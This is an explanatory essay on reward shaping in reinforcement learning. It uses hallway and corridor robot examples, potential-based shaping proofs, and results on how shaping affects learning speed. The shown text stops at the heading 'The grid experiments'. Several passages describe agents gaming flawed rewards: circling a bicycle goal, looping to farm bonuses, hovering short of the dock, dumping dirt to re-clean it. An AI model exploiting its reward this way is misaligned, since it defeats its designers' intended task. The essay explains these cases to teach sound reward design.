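# Specification and efficacy in learning from human guidance: can shaping rewards encode what designers want without distorting it?

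## The two jobs of a reward: stating the task and helping the learner

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or the learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that collects the most reward. A designer writes the rule that produces these numbers, the reward function, and in practice uses it both to define what counts as doing the job well and to give the learner feedback for working out how to do it. Designers add bonuses and penalties to make that feedback more helpful, but these additions sometimes change what counts as doing the job well.

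### A robot in a hallway

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner needs to return to its charging dock. It is in the middle of a hallway nine squares long, and the dock is on the square at the east end, four moves away. Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the usual vocabulary for such problems in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. The robot's current square is the *state*, and the moves it can make, east or west, are the *actions*. Moving west from the westernmost square leaves the robot where it is. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, for every state. "Always go east" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin on every square". A run ends when the robot docks.

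Let the designer pay 1 for docking and 0 for every other move. The learner's aim is to maximise the *return*, the sum of rewards over a run, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, "always go east" has a return of 0.9³ = 0.729 from the middle square, because three unrewarded moves come before the rewarded one. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected return from each state. For "always go east", it is 1 on the square beside the dock, 0.9 one square further away, then 0.81, and so on. A *best policy* is one whose value no other policy exceeds in any state. In this hallway, the only best policy is "always go east".

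The discount rate is part of the task too. Sutton and Barto set an exercise about a robot that receives a reward of 1 for escaping a maze and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The robot shows no improvement however long it trains, because every route that eventually gets out has the same return. Likewise, setting γ to 1 in the hallway makes a 4-move trip and a 4,000-move trip equally good, so the task as written is to dock eventually, although the designer meant it to be to dock quickly.

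### Specification and efficacy

*Specification* is the task a reward function defines, judged by the policies that are best under it. *Efficacy* is how quickly and reliably a given learner reaches good behaviour under that reward function. The hallway example is enough to show the difference.

Go back to γ = 0.9, and replace the docking bonus with a step penalty: the robot gets nothing for docking and loses 1 on every move, the docking move included. A run of k moves now returns −(1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9ᵏ⁻¹), where the docking bonus gave 0.9ᵏ⁻¹. A line of algebra connects the two:

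return under the step penalty = 9 × (return under the docking bonus) − 10

The relation holds for every run, so it also holds for averages over runs. The two reward functions therefore give the same best policy and the same ranking of all the others, which makes them identical as specifications.

The docking bonus and the step penalty are not equally easy to learn from. Suppose a simple learner keeps an estimate of the return for each action on each square, starts every estimate at zero, and picks the action with the higher estimate, breaking ties by coin toss. Under the docking bonus, every estimate stays at zero until the robot first reaches the dock, so it moves at random and takes 52 moves on average to get there from the middle square. Under the step penalty, an action's estimate drops below zero as soon as the robot tries it, so untried actions look better. *Tiered Reward*, by Zhou,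 Raman and colleagues, explains the benefit of step penalties in the same way and treats the choice of task and the speed of learning as separate questions.

If a robot chooses each turn by coin toss in a building where every wrong turn leads back to the entrance, it will take 2,046 moves on average to make ten correct turns in a row, and each further turn required roughly doubles that number. Earlier researchers had concluded that learners without prior knowledge faced this kind of exponential growth in general. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that the problem becomes tractable if the designer penalizes each action or changes the learner's initial estimates.

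That last alternative does not change the reward function. In the hallway, a step-penalty learner that began with every estimate at −10 would make the same choices as the docking-bonus learner that began at 0, given the same coin tosses, so the step penalty would have no advantage. Efficacy therefore depends on both the reward function and the learner, and it makes little sense to call a reward function "easy to learn from" without specifying the learner. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) makes the general point that many reward functions encode the same order of preference but can still produce different behaviour, depending on the agent.

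Two reward functions can also be equally easy to learn and state different tasks. Suppose there is a doormat on the westernmost square, also four moves from the middle, and a run ends at either end of the hallway. One designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for reaching the doormat, and another does the reverse. The problems are mirror images, so a learner with no built-in preference for east or west masters both in the same time, with similar learning curves. But one robot learns to go and charge, and the other learns to go to the front door, where its battery runs down.

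### True reward, shaping reward and advice

The *true reward* is the reward function that measures only the outcomes the designer wants. A *shaping reward* is added to the true reward to guide the learner, which then learns from the sum. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) use the terms this way in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, and they recommend that designers write the two separately and report both totals. *Advice* is a person's or a program's opinion about which states or actions are good, such as "keep heading towards the kitchen", and it may be wrong. It becomes a shaping reward only if somebody converts it into one.

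In the hallway example, the true reward is easy to tell apart from the additions. Driving has no agreed true reward to start from, and Knox and colleagues concede that the boundary is not always clear there. Some cases are still clear. Reaching the destination without a collision is an outcome, while staying in one's lane is a means to it. A penalty for changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

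### What to achieve, and not how

The standard textbooks tell designers to keep guidance of this kind out of the reward. In the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their artificial intelligence textbook, Russell and Norvig consider a vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. It can maximise that score by repeatedly cleaning up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor. They suggest instead awarding a point for each clean square at each time step. Their general rule is that a performance measure should reflect what one wants in the environment, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave.

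Sutton and Barto apply the same rule to chess. The program should earn reward only for winning, because if it also earned reward for capturing pieces, it might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. They write that designers use the reward to communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In a footnote, they suggest the initial policy and initial value function as better places to give the learner prior knowledge.

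Practitioners routinely break the rule, for an understandable reason. A reward that follows it is often *sparse*, meaning that it is zero on most steps. A chess program rewarded only at the end of a game gets very little feedback to learn from, and Sorg observes that a reward for taking the opponent's queen might help it, even though taking queens is not the designer's goal. Such a reward is *dense*, meaning that it gives feedback on most steps, or at least on many more of them. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) explains that a learner may take extremely long to find its first nonzero reward, so a teacher replaces the original reward function with a more informative one. Engineers who train controllers for fast-moving air do the same. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) reports that denser signals and penalties on energy use can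 speed up learning in that field, but that a badly chosen term can bias the agent towards worse behaviour.

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward function overloaded with two jobs, conveying the performance metric and steering the learning. The paper adds that designers seldom follow the advice in Sutton and Barto's textbook. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of 19 published driving studies had shaped their rewards. Booth and colleagues point out that even Sutton and Barto add a bonus to the reward of one agent in their book, Dyna-Q+, to encourage exploration. The bonus grows with the square root of the time elapsed.

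There is also an objection of principle to the rule, which deserves more weight than convenience. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue that an agent with limited powers should often have a reward function that differs from its designer's. They simulated a bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors. The designer's reward was 1 for each worm eaten. The alternative rewarded both eating and actions the bird had not taken recently from its current position. The researchers tuned the weights on these two rewards to maximise the number of worms eaten.

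In one version of the experiment, the bird could detect a worm only when standing on it. With the designer's own reward, it ate about 0.000009 worms per step, far fewer than a bird that moved at random (0.006). With the tuned reward, it ate 0.0745. An agent without these limits, which could keep track of where it had already searched, ate 0.115. The tuned reward weighted novelty almost seven times as heavily as eating, so it misstates the task badly, but it got the designer far more worms.

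The benefit depended on how the bird was limited. In another version, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of moves ahead. The altered reward helped at intermediate planning depths but made no difference when the bird could plan eight or more moves ahead, which was enough to reach food from anywhere. The "what, not how" rule is therefore sound for a learner that will find the best policy, but following it with a weaker learner can reduce performance considerably, unless the designer can supply the guidance without restating the task.

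*On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) recommends first writing rewards that faithfully express the task, and only then adding further knowledge, in a form that does not change the intended behaviour. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the balance between helping the learner and preserving the objective has become a central theme of research on shaping.

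### Two tests for distortion

A shaping reward F *distorts* a task with true reward R if the set of best policies under R + F differs from the set under R. If the two sets are the same, F has *policy invariance*.

In the hallway with its single dock and docking bonus, the designer might add a reward of 0.3 each time the robot enters the square beside the dock, as a hint that it is getting close. Walking straight to the dock from the middle square then gives a discounted return of 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.729 = 0.97. Stepping in and out of the neighbouring square forever, without docking, gives 0.3 × 0.81 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.28, so the hint has distorted the task. With a hint of 0.2, docking is still better, at 0.89 to 0.85. But if the discount rate rises from 0.9 to 0.99, even the smaller hint makes stepping in and out the best policy by a wide margin. This kind of distortion is hard to spot from the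 reward function alone.

Giving the hint reward only once per run would stop the learner from stepping in and out, but one-time rewards don't solve the problem in general. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models for sparse-reward tasks, notes that a one-time milestone bonus can still change which behaviour earns the most reward. Potential-based shaping rewards have been proven to leave the optimal policy unchanged, a property called policy invariance.

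A stricter test is whether the whole ranking of policies stays the same. To apply it, we can replace the doormat at the west end with a staircase. The true reward is 1 for docking and −1 for falling down the stairs. Either event ends the run, and γ is again 0.9. The designer adds a penalty of 0.2 per move to discourage delay.

| Policy, from the middle square | Return under the true reward | Return with 0.2 charged per move |
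|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the dock | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| Move about in the hallway for ever | 0 | −2.00 |
| Go straight down the stairs | −0.73 | −1.42 |

Docking remains the best course from every square, so the penalty satisfies policy invariance. But it reverses the ranking of the other two policies, so a fall now scores better than staying in the hallway. This is harmless if the robot always finds the dock, but if training stops early or a chair blocks the way east, the robot has a reason to take the stairs.

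Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a similar case, a small grid with a goal and a fire, to argue that the best policy alone does not fully describe a task. "Reach the goal as fast as possible" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square. They let a designer state a task as a set of acceptable policies, or more fully as an ordering that marks policies as great, good or ones to avoid. The definition of distortion based on best policies is close to the set, and the stricter test corresponds to the ordering.

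Both tests are useful. Real learners often stop short of the best policy, and then the order of the policies below it determines what they do. But a shaping reward can fail the stricter test merely by reordering policies on which no learner would settle. Most of the theory of shaping concerns the set of best policies, and unqualified "distortion" refers to a change in that set.

Designers and the people who advise them usually know something about how to do the task, though some of what they know is wrong. Can designers put this knowledge into the rewards to help the learner without diverting it from the task they intended?

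## Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known case of a bonus that was meant to help but changed the task. The researchers trained a program to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. Because the program had to solve both problems at once, in their first experiments they gave it a bonus for riding towards the goal, but no penalty for riding away. The program rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point.

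Circling was a good policy under the reward function as written, because part of each circle led towards the goal and earned the bonus, and the rest carried no penalty. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes the researchers' admission that their reward function did reward this behaviour. Klassen also simplifies the case to a short line of states in which every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back together earn 1. An agent that repeats them often enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal.

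Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent started in the top left corner, and the true reward was at the bottom right. The researchers added a bonus of 1 for every move right or down, which sounds like sensible advice. With practice the agent got worse at the task, because it discovered a loop that let it keep collecting the bonus.

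### A bonus for progress in a short corridor

The robot vacuum cleaner can fall into the same trap. Put it in a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with the robot in cell 0 and the dock in cell 4. Docking pays 1 and ends the run, and γ is 0.9. The designer adds a bonus of 0.5 for each step forward and makes no charge for stepping back. Walking straight to the dock then returns

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) + 0.729 = 2.45

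Suppose the robot walks to cell 3 instead, and then steps back and forth between cells 3 and 2 for ever. It collects the first three bonuses, and after that a bonus on every second move:

0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 0.5 × (0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + …) = 3.08

The best policy is now to stop one step short of the dock and hover there.

A bonus below about 0.27 would have left the best policy unchanged. In cell 3, with a bonus of b, stepping into the dock is worth 1 + b and hovering is worth b × (0.9 + 0.9³ + …), or about 4.74b, so hovering is worth more once b exceeds about 0.27. At γ = 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.02, a fiftieth of the reward for docking.

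*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives a general formula for the bonus from such loops. If a bonus rewards every gain in closeness to the goal and subtracts nothing for losses, one trip round a closed loop yields half the total size of the gains and losses along it. This amount is positive unless closeness stays the same all the way round. In one of the paper's grid worlds, an agent that shuttles for ever between two neighbouring squares collects a discounted bonus of about 2.0, while reaching the goal yields at most 1.

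Bonuses can also distort a task that is meant to go on forever. Harutyunyan and colleagues had an agent balance a pole on a moving cart, with a penalty for dropping it and a bonus for pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole leaned. Repeating the rewarded pushes does little harm here, because they keep the pole up. But an agent that holds the pole perfectly upright never earns the bonus, so this ideal behaviour is no longer a best policy.

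### The potential-based form

The obvious repair is to charge for a step back what a step forward pays. In the corridor this works: a step back and a step forward again now lose 0.05 after discounting, and the robot does better to dock. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the version of this repair that works in every task. They start from a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and add the shaping reward

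F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters, and γ is the discount rate of the task. Designers usually choose Φ so that it is higher in states that seem closer to success. The name comes from physics, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends on the heights of the starting point and the end point, whichever path the climber takes.

In the corridor, let the potential be −0.5 for each cell still to go, so that cells 0 to 4 have potentials of −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0. The robot then earns 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50 for its successive steps forward, close to the flat bonus of 0.5, and loses 0.40 for a step back from cell 3. The table compares three courses of action under the true reward, the flat bonus and the potential-based reward.

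| Course, from cell 0 | True reward alone | With the flat bonus | With the potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the dock | 0.73 | 2.45 | 2.73 |
| Walk to cell 3 and hover | 0 | 3.08 | 2.00 |
| Push against the end wall for ever | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

The potential-based reward raises every return by exactly 2, even if the robot never leaves cell 0. In that case, each push against the wall earns 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. Going from cell 3 to cell 2 and back also earns a positive reward, 0.095 per trip. Potential-based rewards therefore work by adding the same total to every course of action, including loops, rather than by making loops unrewarding, so they give the robot no reason to prefer one course of action to another.

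To see why this holds in general, write out the discounted shaping rewards from a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. After N steps, with the agent in some state z, only two terms remain:

γᴺΦ(z) − Φ(s₀)

If the run goes on for ever, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first of these shrinks to nothing. If the run ends in a state with potential zero, it is nothing already. Either way,

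return with shaping = return under the true reward − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence s₀, because it starts there. In the corridor, −Φ(s₀) is the 2 in the table. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) proves the theorem this way. Klassen presents another proof, which subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the value of each action under the best policy. This gives the corresponding equation for the shaped task.

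The equality holds for every run, and so for the average over runs under any policy. From any given state, shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, Φ(s). Potential-based rewards therefore leave the whole ranking of policies unchanged, which passes the stricter test for distortion as well as the basic one. They also preserve the gaps between policies. As the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* point out, a policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the true reward also falls 0.1 short with shaping. In the staircase example, the penalty for each move reordered the policies, which no potential-based reward could have done.

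The proof holds even when the potential is a poor guide to the task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this when it uses AI models to supply the potentials, because incorrect potentials still leave the ranking of policies unchanged. For example, a potential that rises towards the wrong end of the corridor reduces the robot's reward for each step towards the dock, then restores the lost reward on arrival. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that the cancellation happens in every run, so the guarantee also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings, even if the designer uses a full map to compute the potential.

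The idea is older than its name. According to *Reward Shaping*, Porteus established a similar result in 1975 and called it the transformation method.

### What the other half of the theorem means

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some task in which it makes the agent abandon the best policy. A task consists of a true reward and the *dynamics*, the rules that determine which state follows each action. People often quote this result without the qualification in the paper's abstract, that other additions may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

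A result from Jenner and colleagues makes the converse easier to understand. They show that a shaping reward is potential-based, with a bounded potential, exactly when all endless routes from the same state collect the same discounted total of it. If a shaping reward lacks this form, some state has two routes with different totals. We can then choose a true reward that favours the route with the smaller total by slightly less than the difference between the totals. An agent that can choose between the two routes will then take the wrong one.

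Designers can use the same reasoning for a quick check by comparing the shaping rewards earned on two routes of the same length between the same two states. If the totals differ, the reward does not come from a potential. From cell 1 of the corridor, the robot can step forward and then back, or back and then forward. With the flat bonus, it earns 0.5 the first way and 0.45 the second, so the bonus fails the check. With the potential-based reward, it earns 0.285 both ways. A few matching pairs do not rule out a mismatch elsewhere in the task.

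A bonus that fails the check does not necessarily distort the task. A flat bonus of 0.2 also has the wrong form, but it leaves the best policy in this corridor unchanged. *Inverse RL*, another set of lecture notes, includes the general point that once the dynamics and the true reward are fixed, other changes to the reward may also be harmless. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out the full set of changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. In a task with no end, one such change is a bonus that depends on chance but averages the same amount whatever the agent does. The designer has to know the odds to be sure of the average, but people usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know the dynamics.

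Designers often know only part of how an environment works. They may know that a robot moves one square at a time but not where the walls are. Ng and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because it allows any action to lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues' proof covers many of these cases because it needs a weaker condition. Wherever two different next states are possible, it must also be possible, as far as the designer knows, that the agent's action can determine which one occurs. On a grid with unknown walls, potential-based rewards are therefore still the only additions that leave the best policy unchanged in every case the designer has to allow for.

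*When LLM Reward Design Fails* shows how to apply the converse in practice. The rewards that language models wrote in the paper lacked the formula's discount factor, and some included penalties for standing still. The paper correctly concludes that these rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, which is a weaker claim than saying that they distort the task. It raises more concern about bonuses that the agent can collect on every step, since these favour long runs and late finishes.

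### Where a run ends

The guarantee depends on the term γᴺΦ(z) disappearing. Most training runs end after a limited number of steps, and if the final state has nonzero potential, this term stays in the total. The agent's choices affect where the run ends, so the term can change the best policy.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. The good exit gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The worthless exit gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. From a neighbouring state with potential zero, the agent receives 100 + 10γ for the good exit and 1,000γ for the worthless one, where γ is the discount rate. It therefore prefers the worthless exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, which covers practically every value in use.

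With more than one learner, the leftover potential can create new equilibria, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Grześ considers a game in which two players earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. If the game stops after two moves and the losing end state has a large enough potential, losing becomes an equilibrium.

The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state a run ends. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward for the last step to zero instead, but that only moves the problem one step back, because the states just before the end states can also have unequal potentials. Ng and colleagues had dealt with the shaping reward for actions taken in a goal state, but an agent takes no actions there. The potential that matters is the one the formula uses when the agent enters that state.

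The zero rule can make the reward for finishing a job negative. Suppose the corridor's designer assigns potentials of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 to cells 0 to 3, and sets the dock to zero as the rule requires. The last step then has a shaping reward of −1.5, which combines with the 1 for docking to give the robot −0.5 for that step. Docking is still the best choice from cell 3, because the discounted shaping rewards add up to −1.5 whatever the robot does, and only docking earns the 1. Over the whole run, docking returns 0.73 and hovering returns 0, as under the true reward.

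These potentials also show why the formula needs its discount factor. Leaving out γ gives the agent an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for each state it enters, which here is a tenth of that state's potential. Cells 2 and 3 have the highest potentials, so the robot gets a higher return by hovering near them (1.16) than by docking (0.99). The simple penalty for stepping back also has no discount factor, and it worked earlier in the corridor because of the particular numbers used there.

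The discount factor must also match the one the learner applies. This is easy to get wrong when training agents to follow instructions written in a formal logic, as *PlatoLTL* (2026) does. Some methods in that field discount only the steps on which the agent makes a certain kind of progress. If a programmer discounts the shaping rewards the same way, the terms no longer cancel, so *PlatoLTL* requires ordinary discounting there.

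Whether the potential should also be zero when a run reaches a time limit depends on how the learner handles the interruption. If the learner treats the limit as the end of the task, the potential must be zero. If it adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, the potential can stay, because shaping lowers an accurate estimate by Φ(z), which cancels the potential left over at the end of the run. Grześ sets the potential to zero for the state in which the trainer stops a run after a fixed number of steps, but keeps that state's usual potential in runs that pass through it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential in place when time runs out. With their discount rate of 0.99 and limit of 324 steps, the leftover is at most 4% of the largest potential.

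### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for example when a person supplying the hints learns more about the task. Some researchers believed that the potential had to settle down before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise. They add the time of each visit to the formula:

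F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here the agent arrives in its current state at time t and in the next state at time t′. Each potential still appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the terms cancel as before, leaving only the initial potential of the starting state. Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated this with agents whose potentials changed at random and never settled.

Suppose the robot enters cell 3 when the cell's potential is −0.5, and the designer lowers that potential to −1 before the robot's next move. The formula for leaving the cell must still use −0.5. A program that uses the current value gives the robot 0.5 too much reward, and if such changes are frequent and predictable, the robot can learn to seek them out. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a fixed potential is equivalent to a particular set of starting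 estimates, but a changing potential has effects that no choice of starting estimates can reproduce.

### Hints that cannot alter the task

A potential-based reward has no effect on specification. It can hint at where the agent should go, and a bad hint will not change what counts as success. Jenner and colleagues treat all reward functions that differ only by a potential-based reward as one class, and they define a rule for picking a single representative from each class. Researchers can use such a rule to measure how far apart two reward functions are without counting differences in shaping.

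The same property prevents a designer from using potentials to repair a faulty task. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, for example, dumps dirt so that it can score for picking it up again. A potential that is higher when the floor is cleaner penalizes dumping, but cleaning up again cancels the penalty. Over the whole shift, the shaping rewards add up to the same total whether it dumps dirt or not, so dumping remains the best policy. Potentials also cannot make shorter routes more rewarding in Sutton and Barto's undiscounted maze. A potential based on the distance to the exit would point the robot the right way, but the shaping rewards would add up to the same total for every route out, however long. A penalty for each step does make shorter routes more rewarding, because it changes the task.

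This matters most for safety penalties. Khabibullaev and Dandekar study a grid crossed by a strip of lava with one gap in it. Stepping into the lava ends the run with a reward of zero, the same reward the agent gets if time runs out. They use potentials that are negative everywhere except where a run ends. Halfway to the goal, with a potential based on straight-line distance, stepping into the lava gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Stepping into the lava still doesn't become the best policy, because runs that end there receive the same total shaping reward as runs that reach the goal, but only runs that reach the goal receive the true reward.

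A designer might try to discourage the agent from approaching the lava by giving the squares beside it very low potentials. The agent would then lose reward on entering those squares and regain it on leaving them, even if it left by stepping into the lava. However low the potentials, dying would reduce the agent's total reward by no more than before. If the designer thinks that dying is worse than wandering about, the penalty has to go into the true reward, where it will count towards the return. The designer then has to get its size right, because too large a penalty can make staying away from the gap the best policy.

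## Why an unchanged best policy does not mean unchanged learning

Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies, but a learner has to discover that ranking by revising its initial guesses after every reward, and the potential changes those rewards. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) calls the invariance theorem "a fixed-point statement, not a convergence-rate statement". The theorem describes what learning converges to if it converges, and a bad potential can delay that indefinitely. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, researchers understand well when shaping preserves a task, but only partly understand when it makes the task easier.

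### A potential works like a set of starting estimates

The clearest account of what a potential does to a learner comes from Wiewiora, who studied Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After a move that earns r and leads to state s′, it computes an error:

error = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The error is the reward plus the highest discounted estimate for any next action, minus the current estimate, Q(s, a). The learner then multiplies this error by a fixed fraction, the learning rate, and adds the result to Q(s, a).

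Wiewiora compares two such learners, one that receives shaping rewards and one that receives only the true reward but starts with each estimate higher by Φ(s), the potential of the state concerned. If both go through the same sequence of moves, the second learner's estimates stay exactly Φ(s) above the first's.

The proof goes move by move. The gap is Φ(s) at the start, by construction. Suppose it is still Φ(s) after some number of moves, and write Q for the first learner's estimates. On the next move, the first learner's error is

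r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

and the second learner's error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so we can take it outside the maximum, which turns the second expression into the first. Both learners therefore change their estimates by the same amount. The gap between their estimates stays the same after this update and, by the same reasoning, after every later one.

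Most learners choose actions by comparing the estimates within a state. Some always take the action with the highest estimate, some do so except for an occasional random move, and some choose actions with higher estimates more often. Adding Φ(s) to every estimate in a state doesn't change the probability of choosing any action under these rules, so the two learners go through identical training if their random draws are the same.

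We can check this in the five-cell corridor, with potentials of −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0, γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. On its first step forward from cell 0, the shaped learner receives a reward of 0.65 and raises its estimate from 0 to 0.325. The unshaped learner starts with an estimate of −2 and receives no reward. Its estimates in the next cell are −1.5, so its error is 0.9 × (−1.5) + 2 = 0.65, and its estimate rises to −1.675. The two learners' estimates still differ by 2.

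Wiewiora concludes that if a learner keeps its estimates in a table, the designer should set the starting values instead of changing the rewards. With a neural network, setting the starting value for each state is much harder, so shaping may still be useful. *A Unified Framework* also warns against assuming that the equivalence carries over to neural networks.

### How a good potential can stall a learner

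The corridor's potentials rise towards the dock, yet they can stop a robot from ever reaching it. Suppose the shaped learner always takes the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random. If its first move is a push against the end wall, it earns 0.2. Its estimate for pushing is now above zero, while its estimate for stepping forward, which it has not tried, is still zero. So it keeps pushing, and the estimate for pushing climbs towards 2. Walking to the dock would return 2.73, but this learner never tries it. Occasional random moves would eventually get the robot to the dock, but it would keep going back to pushing against the wall until its estimate for stepping forward exceeded the one for pushing.

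The trouble follows from Wiewiora's equivalence, under which these potentials amount to a starting estimate of −2 in a cell from which the best policy returns 0.73. Wiewiora warns that starting estimates below the true values can lead to the exponentially long searches that Koenig and Simmons studied.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition a designer can check. If all estimates start at the same value, the first time the learner tries an action, its estimate rises only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times that value. Ideally, moves to a higher potential should pass this test and all other moves should fail it. In the corridor, the threshold is zero, so pushing against the wall passes when it should fail.

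Their remedy is to add a constant c to the potential of every state except those in which a run ends. This lowers the shaping reward by (1 − γ)c for each step that doesn't end the run, without changing the best policy. With c = 2, pushing against the wall earns nothing and the first step forward earns 0.45, so the robot no longer gets stuck.

Müller and Kudenko tested such shifts on an open grid, where the distance to the goal is a perfect guide. They set the starting estimates to −1, 0 or 1. When only the goal carried a reward, the learner found the best policy within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting estimates. In another test, each state's potential was its true value under the best policy, which should be the best guidance available. With starting estimates of 1 or −1, the learner had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

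Shifts also mattered for neural networks. In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, and it receives a reward of −1 on every step. The researchers used the car's speed as the potential. Only two of the constant shifts they tried led to reliable solutions, and the better one cancelled the step penalty.

The shift causes a problem at the end of a run, where the potential must stay at zero. The whole constant is subtracted from the last step's reward, so with c = 2 the docking step again gets −0.5. On Müller and Kudenko's grid, when each step had a reward of −1, the matching constant was large and negative, so any ending, including running out of time, brought a large reward. In some training runs the agent learned very quickly, and in others it kept going back to a square where an earlier attempt had timed out.

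### Learners that adjust the policy directly

Many current programs choose actions with a neural network instead of a table of estimates. In policy-gradient methods, the network gives the probability of each action, and after a run the method makes each action taken more or less likely according to the return that followed. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) proved in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that potential-based shaping leaves the average of these adjustments unchanged.

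The reason is again that shaping changes the return following a visit to state s by −Φ(s), whichever action the agent takes there. Making one action more likely makes the others less likely, so adjustments to the action probabilities cancel on average when they are all multiplied by the same number.

However, individual adjustments change. For example, an agent might make one choice between two actions that it is equally likely to choose, with rewards of 1 and 0.8, before the run ends. In a simple version of the method, the adjustment towards the better action is half the return if the agent chose that action, and minus half the return if it chose the other.

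| Potential of the starting state | Adjustment after the better action | Adjustment after the worse action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 3 | −1.00 | +1.10 | +0.05 |

With a potential of 0.9, every run moves the policy in the right direction by the same amount. With a potential of 3, choosing the better action makes it less likely next time, and the variance is more than five times what it was without shaping, so it takes many more runs for the updates to average out to the right direction. Gupta and colleagues prove that in one-step problems like this, a positive potential always increases the variance if it is more than twice every action's reward.

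On this result alone, a potential could affect a policy-gradient learner only through noise, but practical programs differ from the setting of the proof. PPO, a common one, uses a second network called the critic to predict returns, and it discounts later rewards more steeply than the task does. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) develops this technique to reduce noise and describes it as a form of reward shaping followed by extra discounting.

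Under the steeper discount, the shaping terms no longer cancel completely. What remains favours actions that lead to higher potentials within the next few steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that this remainder disappears once the critic has learned to subtract the potential from its predictions. Early in training, before the critic has learned this, the potential can steer the policy.

### The grid experiments

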